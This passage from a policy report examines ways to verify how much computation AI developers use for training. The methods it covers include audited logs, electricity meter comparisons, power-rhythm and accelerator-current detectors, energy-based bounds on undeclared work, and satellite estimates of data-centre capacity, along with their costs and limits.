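Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be unreliable if companies had a strong incentive to misreport, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error would still be too large to confirm or rule out the 10^25 run in this example, but small enough to check the 10^26 run. The 6% is their own estimate, and no company has tested it. In their blog post on the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given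 detail".

One of those details is how to convert between chips. The proposal's common unit is the hour on an H100 or its equivalent. An hour on Amazon's Trainium3 is worth 1.27 H100-hours by peak 8-bit speed, but only 0.68 by peak 16-bit speed. Both ratios are reasonable, so a company with many Trainium3 chips could report nearly twice as much computing on them by choosing the 8-bit one. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would let a reader redo the conversion, but converting the hours into operations would also require the precision and utilisation of each job.

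### Using an energy total to find missing jobs

An auditor could look for unlogged jobs by comparing the log with the site's electricity meter readings. VCAD's logs record accelerator-hours, so the auditor would first multiply them by the electricity each hour should use and add an allowance for idle machines.

If the auditor could predict the 40 GWh site's electricity use to within 8%, the error estimated earlier for rack meters on a known type of server, a gap would have to exceed about 3 GWh to stand out. The comparison could reveal that the log left out the 7 GWh pretraining run, and perhaps the 4 GWh experimental branch, but not the 1 GWh of later training. At a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year, 8% is 700 GWh, so a missing run would not show up in the annual total, though a missing hall of servers would.

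Separate comparisons for each cluster and each hour would be much more sensitive. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew about four times as much power when training a language model as when idle. If the log lists a cluster as idle for a week, a meter on its racks should read about a quarter of the training level, or less if the machines were off. An auditor could notice a difference that large without a precise conversion factor.

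The auditor must measure the electricity used per accelerator-hour separately, for example by running a known job. If the auditor instead divided the site's total electricity by the logged hours, the log and the meter would match no matter how many jobs were missing from the log, just as Meta's carbon figures for Llama 3.1 matched its accelerator-hours. Even with a separate measurement, the comparison would not reveal a mislabelled job.

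### Detecting the rhythm of training

A meter that takes readings fast enough can show something about the kind of work being done as well as the amount of electricity used. In a large training run, power dips while accelerators exchange results, in a regular cycle that may take about a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this rhythm with a single meter outside the operator's control. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run. A test for a fixed frequency soon loses it, so the paper adapts a tracking method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

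The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the others. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total prominence along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Prominence is the logarithm of the ratio between the power at a frequency and the median power across the band. Each step to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the path's score, so the path can follow a slow drift but can't jump between random peaks. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the detector reports training.

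Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data centres. In one set, a large training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. In the other set, inference replaced the large run. Each test used 200 five-minute traces of each kind, with the threshold set so that 1% of the inference traces raised a false alarm.

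The detector found every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of them at the largest drift. A simpler fixed-frequency test found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so hourly readings would be useless for this purpose, however accurate.

With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. The researchers therefore designed a further test that combines evidence from many windows. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

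These results are promising, but they come entirely from synthetic data. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces. Nobody has tried the detector on the meter of a working AI data centre. Other equipment and jobs can also have a regular rhythm. When the team simulated five loads that resembled training but did not produce a trained model, three other detection methods labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time.

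A detector of training workloads would be most useful at a site whose operator says it only serves customers, and even a perfect one would add little where the developer openly trains models.

The rhythm might still help check a declared run. If a regulator could follow it throughout, they could count the training cycles, which average power doesn't reveal. At 0.9 cycles a second, the hypothetical developer's 30-day run would have about 2.3 million cycles. Its declared 8 trillion tokens would then average about 3.4 million per cycle, which the regulator could compare with the batch size in the developer's records. However, the batch size would still come from the developer, and the method would fail if the software's cycles didn't match the rhythm in the power.

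### Checking an accelerator against its declared work

A sensor on an accelerator's power cable can show far more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current probe to the cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. All the AI jobs used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson's detector was trained only on declared work, which here meant reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, whereas other researchers have trained detectors on both permitted and forbidden work. It flagged any five-second window that looked different from the declared work, and caught at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training. During continuous monitoring on a separate test day, it found all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically about three seconds after they began.

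The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time, and the test included less than half an hour of inference. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators with a sensor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A practical system would need a much lower rate, or a good way to combine alarms across chips.

An alarm also doesn't mean that the chip was training a model. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

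The method depends on good recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. In a rougher check, the detector used recordings from one day and wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Some mistakes in setting up the reference kept the monitor from raising an alarm when it should have. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known training. A company that runs many models would need far more recordings than this experiment did.

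Deliberate concealment weakens checks of this kind, whether they rely on power, current or the operator's logs.

### How much computation a meter can bound

Finding out that a machine is training is a different task from measuring how many operations it performs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied the second task on Nvidia A100s, an older type of accelerator. They assume that the declared work really took place and ask how much extra work the same energy reading could allow. They express the answer as:

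β = (largest total consistent with the energy − declared operations) ÷ machine's capacity

Capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at its peak speed and the declared precision. With β at 0.1, undeclared work of up to a tenth of capacity would be consistent with the reading.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the energy per operation, which was measured to vary by a factor of 13.5 between the most and least demanding number formats. At the same precision, it still varied by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values being processed, because different values switch different numbers of transistors.

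The table shows the researchers' upper bounds as the verifier learns more. The last column applies them to a group of machines that could do 10^26 operations in a year, about the peak capacity of 3,200 H100s at 16-bit precision. That column is only an illustration, because the researchers have no bound for a whole data centre or for newer chips.

| What the verifier knows | β | Possible undeclared operations |
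|---|---|---|
| Energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Also the chip's operating conditions, and the energy the declared work uses when rerun | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Also that any other work resembles one of two tested language-model jobs | 0.071 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10^24 |

The first bound is cautious, but in laboratory tests with matching total energy, the amount of computation still differed by up to 0.41 on the same scale. The lower bounds require information beyond meter readings, such as the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues consider none of the possible ways to establish that speed ready for use. Even the best case leaves room for more than half the European threshold on this modest group of machines. The much smaller errors in the V100 experiment don't contradict these bounds,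 because its estimator had learned from similar jobs on the same machine.

### Estimating a site's power from outside

Satellite images and building permits need no cooperation from the operator at all. Epoch AI uses both to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centres. Analysts identify the cooling equipment on or around a building, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the units can remove. They then calculate:

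computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

Multiplying the power of the IT equipment by a peak PUE, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole site. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

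Permits and images have different weaknesses. Permits often list backup generators. Companies tend to size these for the whole site, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly fall short of the full load. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Images show what is there, but analysts can misread them. Analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible outdoor fans, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

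Combining sources helps in estimating a site's power capacity. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A building running at that power would use about 1,290 GWh in a year, and a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s would account for about 0.7% of that. A site may also use less than its estimated capacity, and outsiders often don't know which company is using the chips.

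An auditor could use these estimates to check that a company's list of sites is complete, since a building left off the list would be hard to overlook. A site's absence from the database proves little, though. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### Cost, confidentiality and dependence on the operator

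The cost ratings below are rough judgements.

| Option | What it could establish | Cost | What the operator must reveal | Dependence on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of company emissions | Total electricity | Low where audits already exist | Bills and meter records, to the auditor | Moderate, since suppliers can confirm the bills |
| Added audit of one run | Operations in the run | High | Job logs, model size and data records, to the auditor | High, but the auditor can choose the tests |
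| VCAD | Shares of computing by use | High to set up | Shares to the public, logs to the auditor | High |
| Fast meter on a site | Whether a large load has training's rhythm | Low per site | The pattern of activity | Low once installed |
| Sensor on each accelerator | Whether the work matches the declaration | Very high at scale | Detailed readings, and access for reference recordings | Low for readings, high for the reference |
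| Satellite images and permits | Approximate capacity of a site | Low | Nothing | None |

Confidentiality is a more serious problem for detailed sensors than for site meters. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a GPU's magnetic signals revealed the design of the model it was running, so developers would have good reason to object to similar equipment beside their chips. A site meter that takes two readings a second probably reveals much less. VCAD's logs would include the text of customers' conversations unless the customer's contract prevents the company from keeping it. An auditor could probably check the accelerator-hours without reading that text.

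Of these options, only the added audit covers both the operations in a large developer's declared run and the rules for counting them. Its cost would be easier to justify for models declared just below a threshold than for every model on the market. ISO 14064-3 lets a company hire its own auditor, but a regulator could make the auditor more independent by choosing the firm and setting the tests itself, while having the company pay.
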